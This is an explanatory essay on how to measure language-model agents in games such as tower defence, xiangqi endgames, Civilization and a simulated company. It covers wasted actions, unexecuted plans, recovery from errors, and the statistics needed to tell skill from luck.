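Suppose a road runs along the line y = 0.25 and a tower point lies at y = 2.30, which is 2.05 units away. The prompt lists the Archer Tower's range as 3.0, but a separate note defines ranges as diameters, so an Archer Tower at that point reaches only 1.5 units and cannot hit anything on the road. A model that took 3.0 as the radius would wrongly treat the road as within range. That confusion may explain some of the mistakes, but Wang and colleagues attribute them to models not checking their plans.

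The harm from a badly placed tower depends on the level. On level 2, the player starts with 120 gold, exactly the price of an Archer Tower, and gets nothing back for selling one. An agent that opens by building an Archer Tower on a useless point has spent its whole budget and cannot undo the purchase. On level 1, the player starts with 500 gold and a sale returns the full price, so the agent could recover by selling the tower. The valid action ratio counts the purchase as one valid action on either level.

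The models were also weak at choosing actions that served more than one purpose. Human experts often sent the hero to collect coins and fight nearby enemies on the same trip, but Wang and colleagues never saw a model do this.

The models also used many actions badly. They left towers without upgrades despite having plenty of gold, sent reinforcements to empty areas and used the hero's fire attack, which uses up 100 of the hero's 1,600 health, when no enemies were around. The paper does not count these faults, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the gap in score.

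An example prompt in the paper shows how easily valid but useless actions build up. The player orders the hero to fetch a coin, then repeats the order three times while the hero is on its way. The game records all four orders as successful. Meanwhile, the player has 254 gold, enough to upgrade both of its Archer Towers at 120 each.

The hero is slow and needs about 12 turns to reach the coin after the first of those orders. An agent that repeated the order on every turn would add about 12 valid actions to its record without affecting the game. The experts had less reason to do this because they could leave the mouse alone while the hero walked. They issued between 40 and 110 actions a minute, compared with the models' 187.

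It isn't always obvious which actions are wasted, though. The game pays 50 gold for each friendly knight killed by the hero's fire, and reinforcements cost nothing, so an agent can earn money by sending knights to an empty field and setting fire to them. A researcher who counted every such seemingly absurd order as a mistake would penalise the agent for finding this strategy.

### Missing tool calls and forbidden controls

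TowerMind's error codes cover the state of the game, such as how much gold the player has. GameWorld's invalid action rate, described earlier, ignores the state. Ouyang and colleagues divide the failures it counts into two categories:

- **No tool call.** The reply contains no command that the harness can execute. The model may have answered in ordinary prose, or its reasoning may have run on so long that the harness cut off the reply before the command was complete.
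- **Out of space.** The reply contains a command, but the command is not one the game allows, or it lacks a required detail. One example is an instruction to craft a workbench, which would bundle several steps into one.

The harness would reject the workbench command even if the player had all the wood it needed.

Of the 18 combinations of model and controls, 15 had an invalid action rate below 0.1%. The table shows the other three, plus two for comparison. With named actions, the harness converts the model's choice into key presses or mouse movements:

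| Model | Controls | No tool call | Out of space | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | Named actions | 7.6% | 0.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Named actions | 2.7% | Under 0.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Keyboard and mouse | Under 0.1% | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Keyboard and mouse | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Named actions | Under 0.1% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

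The split suggests different remedies. GLM-4.6V usually failed to produce a command, so allowing longer replies or giving stricter format instructions might fix most of its errors. UI-TARS-1.5-7B nearly always produced a command but sometimes chose one the game didn't permit, and longer replies would not help with that.

Neither remedy would probably improve the results much. GLM-4.6V wasted about 8 of every 100 actions but completed about as many tasks as Qwen3-VL-235B, which wasted almost none. Their 0.6-point difference is smaller than the usual variation when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the whole test. Qwen3-VL-30B almost stopped omitting tool calls when it switched to the keyboard and mouse, but it completed about the same number of tasks.

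The models did worst in the four simulation games, which include running a shop, gathering materials in a copy of Minecraft, a shooter and a cooperative puzzle game. The best result with either set of controls was 3 of 20 tasks (15%), while a human novice completed 60%. Because the group includes the shooter and the puzzle game, the low figure does not come from resource management alone.

Ouyang and colleagues also measure progress, which is how far the agent got from its starting score towards the target. One agent in the Minecraft copy kept mining the right material but ran out of actions at 90% of the target, so its game counts as a failure on completion but scores 90% on progress. Such near misses were not typical of the simulation games, where the best model's average progress was only 21%.

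Progress can also overstate an agent's skill in games that end quickly. When an agent dies, the harness restarts the game within the same limit of 100 actions and keeps the best result so far. An agent that keeps dying after about ten actions therefore gets about ten attempts, and a single lucky attempt can determine its score.

### Moves that change nothing and purchases that achieve nothing

*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) tests language models on simple arcade-style games. It uses a measure called the meaningful step ratio to detect legal moves that change nothing, such as walking into a wall, which GameWorld counts as valid.

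Applying this idea to TowerMind requires comparing an action's result with what would have happened if the player had done nothing, because enemies keep moving and the state changes whatever the player does. Sending the hero to a coin passes this test, but repeating the order does not.

Building a tower that can never hit anything also counts as a meaningful step, because it reduces the player's gold and adds a tower to the map. Suppose an agent builds such a tower, sends the hero to a coin and then repeats that order 12 times. All 14 actions are valid, so the valid action ratio is 100%. Only the first two change anything, so the meaningful step ratio is 14%. Of those two, only the trip to the coin could help, and only if the agent later spends the gold on something useful.

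A researcher can identify the useless tower only by connecting each action to the final result. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing world. The agents have different roles and abilities, and each task takes more than 50 rounds. In one example, miners, woodcutters, guards and an alchemist together make a magic staff. The researchers trace which actions depended on which earlier ones, then calculate what share of the team's effort contributed to the outcome.

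Suppose a woodcutter delivers ten logs and the staff requires two. Every delivery was valid and changed the state, so neither of the simpler ratios would reveal that eight of the logs contributed nothing.

Measuring contribution can make precautions look like waste. A guard may stand all game at a gate that is never attacked, and a scout may search a valley and find it empty. Neither affected the outcome, but both may still have been sensible decisions. A low share of useful effort is therefore a reason to look at the trace, but it doesn't prove that the agent planned badly.

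Shu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The best model completed 52% of the tasks. Common problems included communication breakdowns, confusion about roles and losing track of the shared plan.

### Plans written in advance and plans corrected along the way

In all of these games, the agent sees the result of one action before choosing the next. *HeroBench* (2025) instead has the model write a complete plan for gathering materials, crafting equipment and fighting, and a simulator then executes the plan. This tests foresight more directly because the model has to work out every dependency before it starts.

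The two approaches can give very different figures for the same mistake. For example, finishing Minecraft takes about 13 main steps, from making stone tools to killing the Ender Dragon. One step is lighting the portal needed to enter a dimension called the Nether, usually with flint and steel. Suppose that a model knows every step except lighting the portal, and that each step depends on the one before.

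If the model writes the whole plan in advance, the three steps before the portal succeed and the other nine fail, so 3 of its 12 actions (25%) are valid. If it gets feedback after each step, the portal step fails once, the model makes the flint and steel, and all the other steps succeed, so 13 of its 14 actions (93%) are valid.

Both figures are correct. The plan written in advance shows that the model forgot something, but its nine failures all come from one omission, so they overstate how much the model didn't know. Step-by-step feedback shows that the model could recover, but it almost completely hides the gap in the original plan. A researcher could learn more from a plan checked at the end by reporting how far it got before the first failure, then fixing each error and continuing, to count the separate errors.

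Recovery matters a great deal in practice. In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, described how four agents killed the dragon in a randomly generated world. Each agent controlled one player by writing programs with Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. The agents had no assigned roles and planned the whole route themselves. They reached the main steps at these times:

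| Step | Time since the start |
|---|---|
| Stone tools | 6 minutes |
| Iron tools and a bucket | 14 minutes |
| Flint and steel | 1 hour 4 minutes |
| Nether portal | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| Nether fortress | 2 hours 57 minutes |
| Ender pearls | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| Blaze rods | 4 hours 17 minutes |
| Eyes of Ender | 10 hours 43 minutes |
| Stronghold | 13 hours 17 minutes |
| The End, the dragon's dimension | 13 hours 33 minutes |
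| All ten of the crystals that heal the dragon | 26 hours 34 minutes |
| Ender Dragon dead | 27 hours 14 minutes |

The agents completed the whole chain of dependencies, which is far beyond anything in the older tests. They wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times, about once every 11 minutes per agent. A fixed plan would have failed long before the end, but these agents debugged their own programs and recovered one another's lost items.

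The timings also show that the later steps were harder, so quick early progress was a poor guide to how long the rest would take. The agents had ender pearls and blaze rods after little more than four hours, but took over six more to make the Eyes of Ender, which players craft from those two materials. Destroying the crystals took another 13 hours, almost half the total.

This was a single success on the Easy setting, so it shows that such agents can finish the game but not how often they would. It also doesn't separate good planning from persistence, because a team that can die 605 times and keep playing may succeed with plans that would be hopeless if each player had only one life.

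A larger team of strong models managed its resources much worse. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents that spent three hours in a survival world with the goal of building a thriving civilization. They harvested almost every tree within reach of their starting point in 90 seconds, and spent the run in crowded shelters rationing scarce food. Each agent had a good reason to collect wood, so judging each action separately would not reveal the problem.

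The agents also kept a ration ledger, issued permits and sent about 5,900 messages, or roughly 39 per agent per hour, compared with about two for the team that killed the dragon. The two experiments differed in their models, goals and team sizes, so the comparison doesn't show that sending fewer messages works better. But it is a good reason not to treat a high message count as a sign of progress. Success is also hard to judge with this goal, because a simulator can't check whether a civilization is thriving until someone defines "thriving."

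### Removing an action and replaying the game

TowerMind allows a more direct test of whether an action was useful, because the same seed and actions always produce the same game. A researcher could replace one action with "do nothing", replay the rest and compare the scores. If three more enemies get through without a particular tower, that tower was worth three points in that game. Removing the tower might also shift later random events, such as damage rolls, so the test would be more reliable over many games.

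The replay would understate the harm done by a bad purchase. If the researcher removes the useless Archer Tower on level 2, the player keeps 120 gold, but that gold may go unused because the agent chose its later actions after spending it. To measure the harm, the researcher would have to let the agent continue from that point and make new choices, preferably several times.

A simulator that checks every action can show which rule an order broke, but not why the agent broke it. If a tower order fails for lack of gold, the model may have misread its balance, failed to account for the price or expected a coin to arrive in time. All three mistakes produce the same error code. Changing the prompt can help distinguish them. For example, researchers can print the price next to the balance and check whether the errors stop.

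The checks also cover only the situations that the designers included. Every wave in TowerMind follows a script, so a good score is no evidence that an agent could cope with an opponent who looked for the weak side of its defences. A text-only game takes about seven minutes to run, which is too short to show whether an agent would stay within its budget over a simulated year of running a business.

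## Whether agents carry their plans through

A strong opponent can take advantage of a bad plan, unlike the scripted waves in TowerMind. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) tested whether language-model agents could win from a winning position against such an opponent. Their test, XiangqiBench, uses Chinese chess (xiangqi), which resembles Western chess but has some different pieces, such as a cannon that captures by jumping over another piece.

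### Winning positions that agents lose

XiangqiBench has 119 endgames, nearly all from one classical collection. In each, the agent plays Red and can force checkmate whatever Black does. Pikafish, a strong xiangqi engine, plays Black. The agent gets credit only for winning within 40 plies (a ply is one move by one side), not for good moves along the way. The forced wins take 3 to 11 plies.

In the main condition, "Sighted", the agent gets the board and a list of legal moves after every move. It can also try a sequence of moves on a copy of the board. Twelve models played each endgame three times and won 178 of the 4,284 games (4.2%).

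Invalid actions explain few of the failures. Illegal moves, missing commands and too many actions in one turn ended 142 games, while 3,124 ended with Red unable to move, usually because of checkmate. Qwen 3.7 Max was an exception, losing 91 of its 357 games through invalid or missing commands, so its results probably understate how well it plays.

Chai and colleagues stored a reference first move for each endgame, usually the one the engine ranked highest. The models played this move in 1,117 games (26.1%) but won only 155 of those (13.9%), a shortfall the paper calls the conversion gap. They won only 0.8% of the games they began with any other move.

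| Model | Played the reference first move | Won the game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.9% | 9.0% |
| All 12 models | 26.1% | 4.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 would score about equally on a test of the first move alone, but Gemini won more than twice as many games.

In one endgame, Red can win in three moves by advancing a horse, sacrificing a rook and giving checkmate with a cannon. Qwen 3.7 Max worked out the whole sequence before its first move and then played it. DeepSeek V4 Pro began with the same horse move, so a test that scored only the first move would give both models full marks. After getting the same reply, DeepSeek moved its rook to the wrong square, mistakenly stating that the move gave check, and Black immediately checkmated it.

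### Why scoring the first move overstates ability

The agent has to get the later moves of the solution right as well as the first. The average win rate was 11.1% for endgames that take 5 plies to win, 6.1% for 7 plies, 2.9% for 9 and 1.8% for 11, so it roughly halved with each extra move by Red. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, although the longer endgames may also be harder in other ways.

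The first move is also easier to guess than the number of legal moves suggests. A player choosing at random among all legal moves would find the reference move 3.3% of the time, which implies about 30 legal moves per position. About 11% of legal first moves give check, or roughly three per position. If nearly all the reference moves are checks, which seems likely in puzzles built on forcing play, a player who picked a check at random would find the reference move about a third of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 opened with a check in about 96% of their games. They found the reference move more often than picking checks at random would, but the average model did not. A matching first move may therefore reflect a habit of giving check rather than a calculated win.

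The opponent's strength also matters. Pikafish could not load two of the endgames, so a simpler program defended them. The models won 39 of 72 games (54%) on those two, compared with 3.3% on the other 117. The two positions may be easier for other reasons, but a test with a weak defender could make the models look much better at finishing games.

XiangqiBench also had a fault in its harness, which reported after every move that neither player was in check, even when one was. Chai and colleagues later fixed this and retested the two strongest models on positions that each had already won at least once. Gemini won 48.3% of these games, compared with 51.7% before, and GPT-5.5 won 39.7%, compared with 50.8%. The earlier figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked positions the models had won. But there is no sign that the fault had prevented many wins.

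### Winning once and winning every time

With three attempts at each endgame, Chai and colleagues could calculate two further measures:

- **pass@3** is the share of endgames that the model won at least once in three attempts.
- **pass^3** is the share that it won all three times.

Gemini 3.1 Pro won 46 of the 119 endgames at least once (38.7%) but only 7 of them every time (5.9%). GPT-5.5 won 21 at least once and 3 every time. The paper calls the difference between winning at least once and winning every time the consistency gap. Somebody who saw only Gemini's best attempt at each endgame would think it could solve more than a third of them.

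Any model that wins inconsistently will win more endgames at least once than every time. If Gemini had the same 22.1% chance on every endgame, it would win 52.7% of them at least once and 1.1% every time. The actual gap is narrower because Gemini is much better at some endgames than others. But even on the 46 endgames it won at least once, it won only 57% of its games, so a single attempt at one of these would often fail to show that Gemini could solve it.

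### Simulations in which the agent plays both sides

The third gap concerns the tool for trying out moves. The agent writes a sequence of up to eight plies, including Black's replies, and the harness reports whether the sequence is legal. The tool does not suggest moves or evaluate the position.

Of the 6,749 simulations that the harness accepted, 32.3% stopped on an illegal move. The share that contained only legal moves fell from 96.3% for one-ply simulations to 47.6% for three or four plies and 37.4% for five to eight. This drop makes sense because the agent had a list of legal moves for the current position but not for the positions it was simulating. Longer simulations therefore test the same skill as ChessArena's blindfold mode, in which the model has to work out where the pieces are.

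The harness rejected another 4,593 requests because the agent had used up its allowance for the turn, which was normally one simulation. The prompt stated this limit.

A legal sequence may also fail to predict what Black will do. In 1,677 cases, an agent simulated a fully legal sequence with at least one Black reply and then played the sequence's first move. Black's actual reply differed from the simulated one in 49.3% of these cases. The simulated reply may still have been a good one, since Black may have several equally good defences. But a forced win needs an answer to every reply, so if Black has three legal moves, finding a checkmate after only one of them doesn't show that the plan works.

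The tool was still useful. When Chai and colleagues removed it in the retest, GPT-5.5's win rate fell from 39.7% to 25.4% and Gemini's from 48.3% to 33.3%. GPT-5.5's drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but Gemini's could be.

A second condition hid the board after the start and removed the simulation tool, and the average win rate fell from 4.2% to 1.8%. The drop was largely due to the prompt, rather than a failure to remember the position, because the prompt described the standard opening position although the game started from an endgame. About 70% of the illegal moves that agents tried on their first turn would have been legal only in the standard opening. With a better prompt but still no updated board or simulations, Gemini won 41.7% of games on its retest positions, compared with 20.0% under the original prompt. GPT-5.5 won 38.1%, compared with 9.5%.

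### Information that agents do not look up

An endgame lasts only a few moves, and the agent always has the same goal. In Civilization VI, players build cities, develop technology and compete for hundreds of turns, and they can win in six ways. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) connected language models to the game through 76 tools and ran 23 full games against the built-in opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 won 2 of 8 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 1 of 6, GPT-5.4 won none of 8 and Kimi K2.5 lost its only game. Three wins are too few to rank the models, so the researchers studied the traces.

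A human player can glance at the map and the scores at any time. In CivBench, the agent learns about most of the world only by calling a tool. If it never asks how close its rivals are to winning, it may not find out until the game is over. Andrews and colleagues measure how often agents look beyond their immediate surroundings:

- Proactive monitoring rate = calls to strategic monitoring tools ÷ all tool calls, excluding routine ones such as ending the turn

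The rate ranged from 0.96% to 2.13% across the four models. These figures are hard to interpret alone. The agents' written playbook recommended three strategic checks every 20 turns, or 45 in a 300-turn game. An agent that followed this advice and made 3,000 counted calls in total would have a rate of only 1.5%. An agent could also raise its rate by repeating the same query or by making fewer calls of other kinds.

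The playbook recommended checking each player's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but the agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check at least 20 turns before the end would have revealed the threat. In 8 of them, the agent did not check during the last 20 turns.

Checking might not have prevented those losses, since the agents did check in the other 12 games and still lost. Twenty turns may be too little time to stop a rival, or the agents may not have known how. They may also have missed the 8 warnings simply because they checked infrequently. An agent that checked every 33 turns, whatever was happening, would miss a 20-turn window about 40% of the time, which is the share these agents missed. The agents also didn't check more often as the end of the game approached, when missing a threat would do the most harm.

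### Scoring a commitment

The playbook also included an instruction to keep a diary with concrete plans for the next 5 to 10 turns. Andrews and colleagues compared these plans with what the agent did next. Their measure has the confusing name "reflection–action gap", or RAG, although a higher score means that the agent carried out more of its plans:

- RAG@10 = (commitments executed within 10 turns + half of those partly executed) ÷ all commitments

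In a sample diary entry from turn 87, the agent plans to finish off a barbarian warrior, move a settler east and found a city at position (15, 25) on turn 89. Suppose it does the first two. If it founds the city on turn 93, four turns late, the third commitment still scores 1. If the settler is still on its way on turn 97, that commitment could reasonably be labelled "partly executed", which scores 0.5, and the whole entry would score (2 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 83%.

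Suppose an enemy army appears near (15, 25) on turn 90. An agent that keeps its settler safe at home scores 0 for the commitment, while one that founds the city in front of the army scores 1. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish sensible replanning from poor follow-through.

Agents carried out between 48.2% and 65.8% of their commitments within 10 turns, counting partial execution as half. Allowing more time helped only a little:

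| Time allowed | All commitments | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 40.8% | 44.1% | 50.0% | 33.6% |
| 10 turns | 57.7% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 48.2% |
| 20 turns | 63.4% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 57.3% |

After 20 turns, the agents still had not executed 27.5% of their commitments, so delay alone can't explain most of the shortfall. Plans they did not carry out within 10 turns include "Found second city" and "Check victory progress". The second would be hard to explain as replanning, because a check takes one tool call.

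The sample is small (142 commitments from 27 diary entries), and the researchers did not choose the entries at random. Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model, extracted and labelled the commitments. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 of them and gave the same label as the model on 92. This agreement is reassuring, but Haiku belongs to the same family as one of the agents it assessed, and its output was unusable for six of GPT-5.4's entries.

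An agent can also score high without playing well. Claude had the lowest score but two of the three victories, while GPT-5.4 scored 15 points higher and won nothing. These results give no evidence that following plans wins games, though there are too few wins to show that it doesn't help. An agent could reach 100% by planning only things it was bound to do, such as continuing its current research, so it can raise its score by attempting less, as with the valid action ratio.

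Another benchmark called *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to tell sensible replanning from neglect. It uses Civilization V and statistical models trained to estimate each player's chance of winning on every turn. Most of the language models changed the type of victory they were pursuing about two to six times a game, usually when their chances were already low. An agent is more likely to be right to drop a plan in a hopeless position than when it is comfortably ahead. These estimates are imperfect, however. The game's own AI also carried out the detailed moves, so this CivBench tests the choice of a plan more than its execution.

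### A year of running a company

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated company for one year. The company has $200,000, eight employees and a payroll that grows with each completed task. The agent accepts contracts from six clients, assigns employees to them and decides when to let time pass. A contract's deadline starts running when the agent accepts it, and missing the deadline brings a penalty.

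About a third of the clients are adversarial. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own failures. It also loses all but the last 20 turns of its conversation history, so it has to write anything it will need later on a scratchpad.

Twelve models each played three seeds. He and colleagues list these average final funds on the project's website, while the bankruptcies are from the paper:

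| Player | Average final funds | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.00 million | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $409,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $203,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $138,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $104,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | $91,000 | 2 of 3 |
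| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $66,000 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $39,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $25,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Simple rule | $0 | 3 of 3 |

That makes 14 bankruptcies in 36 runs, but the website lists only 10. Some of the final funds also differ slightly between the two versions. These discrepancies do not account for the large lead of the top three models.

The simple rule always accepts the best-paid contract and assigns everyone to it, so adversarial clients can easily exploit it. Beating it is therefore weak evidence of good management. A better rule can be much harder to beat. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that another simple rule did better than nearly all the models in CEO-Bench, a similar test from Princeton University that lasts 500 simulated days.

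He and colleagues identify three main reasons for missed deadlines: accepting work from adversarial clients, choosing employees who are too slow for the task, and spreading employees over too many tasks. They attribute 47% of bankruptcies to adversarial clients. No whole number of runs out of 14 or 10 gives that percentage, so it may be a share of failed tasks instead.

Taking on too much work does so much damage because it can make every contract late. Suppose the employees can do 320 units of work a day, and each contract requires 800 units within seven working days. If the agent accepts one contract at a time, the team finishes each in two and a half days and completes seven in 17.5 days, all on time. If it accepts all seven at once and splits everyone's time equally, the team still finishes after 17.5 days, but every contract is more than ten days late, so the company gets penalties instead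 of income for the same work.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not follow its own plan. On turn 7, it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a task was feasible and a rule to do one task at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four tasks without inspecting them. Over the run, it averaged about seven tasks at once. Understaffing caused 41% of its 17 failures, and those tasks would have succeeded with all eight employees assigned to them.

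He and colleagues interpret this as a gap between reasoning and execution. But their prompt included the instruction "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible", which contradicts Sonnet's rule. Sonnet may have been following the prompt instead of forgetting its plan. That would explain running two or three tasks at once better than running seven, since the prompt also included a warning that employees split their time between tasks.

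Grok 4.20 correctly noted that it had one month of money left, but later accepted work from a client whose tasks it had never completed successfully. It also left one task unfinished for 81 days. He and colleagues connect this inaction to its rate of 0.92 commands per turn, which they call the lowest of any model, but their table has three models with lower rates. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, issued 0.24 commands per turn and never went bankrupt, so a low command rate by itself is a poor sign of trouble.

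Even Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes broke its own rules. It rewrote its scratchpad about 34 times per run and kept a list of clients to avoid, but in one run it accepted a contract from a client on the list. That run ended with $750,000, its weakest result among those the paper describes in detail.

### Tracking the economy, losses and visibility

A single final figure, such as company funds, cannot show when an agent got into difficulty. *From Winning to Understanding*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, presents a test that takes several measurements during 30-minute matches of Red Alert, a real-time strategy game, including economic growth, spending, the ratio of losses in combat, and how much of the map the player can see.

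Together, these measures can distinguish defeats that look identical in a table of wins and losses. For example, two agents might both lose after 28 minutes. One stops expanding its economy after 8 minutes and can't replace its soldiers. The other has plenty of money but hardly scouts, and loses most of its army in a surprise attack after 20 minutes. The first agent needs to manage its economy better, but more money would probably not have saved the second.

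Each measure has a weakness. An agent can improve its visibility by sending scouts everywhere without using what they find, and it can keep its losses low by never fighting. As in TextStarCraft II, a program carries out the models' broad orders, so combat losses partly reflect how well the program fights.

None of the six models was best at everything. Some managed the economy well but coordinated their forces poorly, while others followed human instructions precisely but struggled against opponents that adapted.

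### Recovering from errors and remembering details

In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer models in a survival game where agents gather food, make equipment, build shelters and explore dungeons. Fourteen agents shared one world for seven hours. They could act directly or write programs that kept running between their decisions.

The agents nearly always recovered from errors that the game reported. Every agent that starved eventually found food, and every builder that chose an invalid site eventually found a valid one. Of the agents that ran short of materials or lost a fight, all but one later succeeded at the same kind of task.

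The recovery measure ignores how long an agent took to recover. MiMo v2.6 Pro received 468 rejections for invalid building sites and issued only 7 successful siting commands, a valid action ratio of about 1.5%. It still gets the same tick for recovery as an agent that found a valid site on its second try. The tick shows that the agent didn't give up, but readers need the number of rejections to see how slowly it learned.

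The agents did worse when no error message prompted them. Ten of the 14 completed the cycle of sowing, harvesting and cooking, but none cooked more than one type of meal. Twelve filled no more than two of their five equipment slots.

The clearest example of agents leaving a plan unfinished is the lock on a shelter's door. Five agents completed all 37 pieces of a shelter, which took hundreds of actions, and the final step was to fit a lock. A lock requires two units of wood and one of stone, and it appears on the same page of the guide as the rest of the shelter. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder fitted one, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other things without doing so as soon as the game's counter reached 37 of 37.

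Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents focused on the pieces, and that they overlooked the lock because it had no counter. This is plausible, but an agent might also decide that it doesn't need a lock. Rerunning the test with the lock added to the counter would help distinguish the two explanations.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted the lock and came third with 46.0 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 48.7. With a lock, it would have scored 50.1 and come first, because the lock is worth 27 of the 100 points for building, and building makes up 15% of the overall score.

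Models that took more actions did not always score higher. Gemini 4 Argon took 1,935 actions and scored 44.9, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 13,117 and scored 25.2. Lin and colleagues link the difference to the use of reliable programs instead of individual commands. But each model played only once, in a world shared with the others, so the ranking could change in another run.

### Why traces rarely establish causes

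Traces show failures that the final result does not show, such as a missed warning, a broken rule or hundreds of repeated errors. Showing that one of these failures caused a defeat is much harder, because models differ in many ways at once.

In XiangqiBench, removing the tool for simulating moves lowered the win rates of both models that Chai and colleagues retested. Comparing traces from different models had hidden this benefit. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 used the tool for 45% and 44% of their actions, yet Gemini won 22.1% of its games and DeepSeek 0.3%, probably because DeepSeek was much worse at using what it simulated.

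How well a game is going can also affect how an agent plans. Agents in XiangqiBench spent 14.9% of their calls recording their reasoning in games they won and 7.6% in games they lost. More careful thought may have helped them win, or they may have had more to think about when they were in good positions. Similarly, frequent changes of strategy may cause an agent to lose, or the agent may change strategy because it is already losing.

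In YC-Bench, the three most successful models used the scratchpad much more than most of the others, and He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to it more often per turn than GLM-5 but finished with less than a tenth as much money. Scratchpad use may improve results, or it may just be more common among stronger models.

To test the role of memory, He et al. reran the test, changing only how much conversation history four models kept. Increasing it from 20 to 30 turns more than doubled GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds, but GPT-5.4 did worse, and all four models declined when they kept still more. Keeping more history was therefore not a reliable fix for forgetting, though with only three seeds per setting, chance could explain much of the difference.

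Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried a similar approach with the card game Earthborne Rangers. Agents that received all the advice an experienced player could think of achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives than agents that took their own notes over ten games. The advised agents still scored well below an expert's 20, so a lack of good advice was not their main problem.

Researchers can also test a suspected weakness on its own in a shorter game. *RTSGameBench* does this for real-time strategy, with small scenarios that each emphasise one strategic demand. In Civilization VI, agents may be losing because they fail to check every player's progress towards victory. Researchers could test this directly by sending them that information automatically every 20 turns. If agents still lost as often, the failure to check would probably not be the cause.

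## Separating skill from luck

Suppose researchers gave the Civilization VI agents those automatic updates, and the agents won 3 of their next 10 games after winning 3 of the original 23. Their win rate would have more than doubled, but even if the updates made no difference, at least three of the six wins would fall in the last ten games by chance about a quarter of the time.

Luck can affect a game score in several ways:

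- The game deals the agent good cards, rolls good dice or puts valuable resources near its base.
- The agent gets a better seat or role, such as moving first.
- The agent happens to face weak opponents.
- The model's replies vary between runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.
- The researchers run the agent several times and report the best result.

Playing more games averages out the luck of the dice and the variation in replies. But if the agent always moves first, always meets the same weak opponent or gets credit only for its best run, the score will be misleading however many games it plays.

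### How many games a comparison needs

A player with no advantage over its opponent has a 50% chance of winning each game. Five games can produce 32 equally likely sequences of wins and losses. Five of those contain exactly four wins and one contains five, so such a player wins at least four of five games 19% of the time (6 ÷ 32).

Picking the best of several results makes it much easier to mistake luck for skill. If five agents play five games each, with a 50% chance of winning each game, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them wins four or more. The same is true of a single such agent that plays five series of five games if the researchers report only the best series.

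The usual 95% confidence interval for a win rate p over n games is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For an agent that wins 60% of 30 games, the margin is about 18 percentage points, so its true win rate could plausibly be from 42% to 78%. Halving the margin takes four times as many games.

Before running a test, researchers can calculate how many games they need to detect an advantage of a given size. The table uses the standard convention, which is a 5% risk of detecting an advantage that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does:

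| True win rate | Games needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 70% | About 47 |

These figures apply when two agents play each other. If each agent plays a built-in opponent instead, both win rates are uncertain, and telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 games per agent. With 60 games per agent, as in the StarEvolve tests, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 25 percentage points. Finding no clear difference in a small study is therefore poor evidence that two agents are equally good.

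### Winning once and winning every time

The pass@3 and pass^3 measures from XiangqiBench extend to any number of attempts k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the formulas are:

- Success in at least one attempt (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- Success in every attempt (pass^k) = pᵏ

An agent that wins half the time has an 87.5% chance of winning at least once in three attempts and a 12.5% chance of winning all three. With ten attempts, the figures are 99.9% and 0.1%. The agent is equally good in each case, so either score means little unless the researchers state whether the agent had to win once or every time, and how many attempts it had.

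Success in at least one attempt is a sensible measure if someone can easily check the results and keep the best, as with a computer-checked proof. Success in every attempt is a better measure if each failure has serious consequences. In a game with a lot of luck, the first measure can make a very poor agent look good. An agent with a 50% chance of winning each game by luck alone has an 87.5% chance of winning at least one of three.

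Researchers can't use an average win rate across different tasks to calculate an agent's chance of winning a task at least once in k attempts, or its chance of winning all k. If an agent always wins half the tasks and never wins the rest, its average win rate is 50%. Both measures are also 50% for any value of k, because repeating a task never changes the result. Researchers have to run each task several times, estimate the measures for each task, and then average them across tasks.

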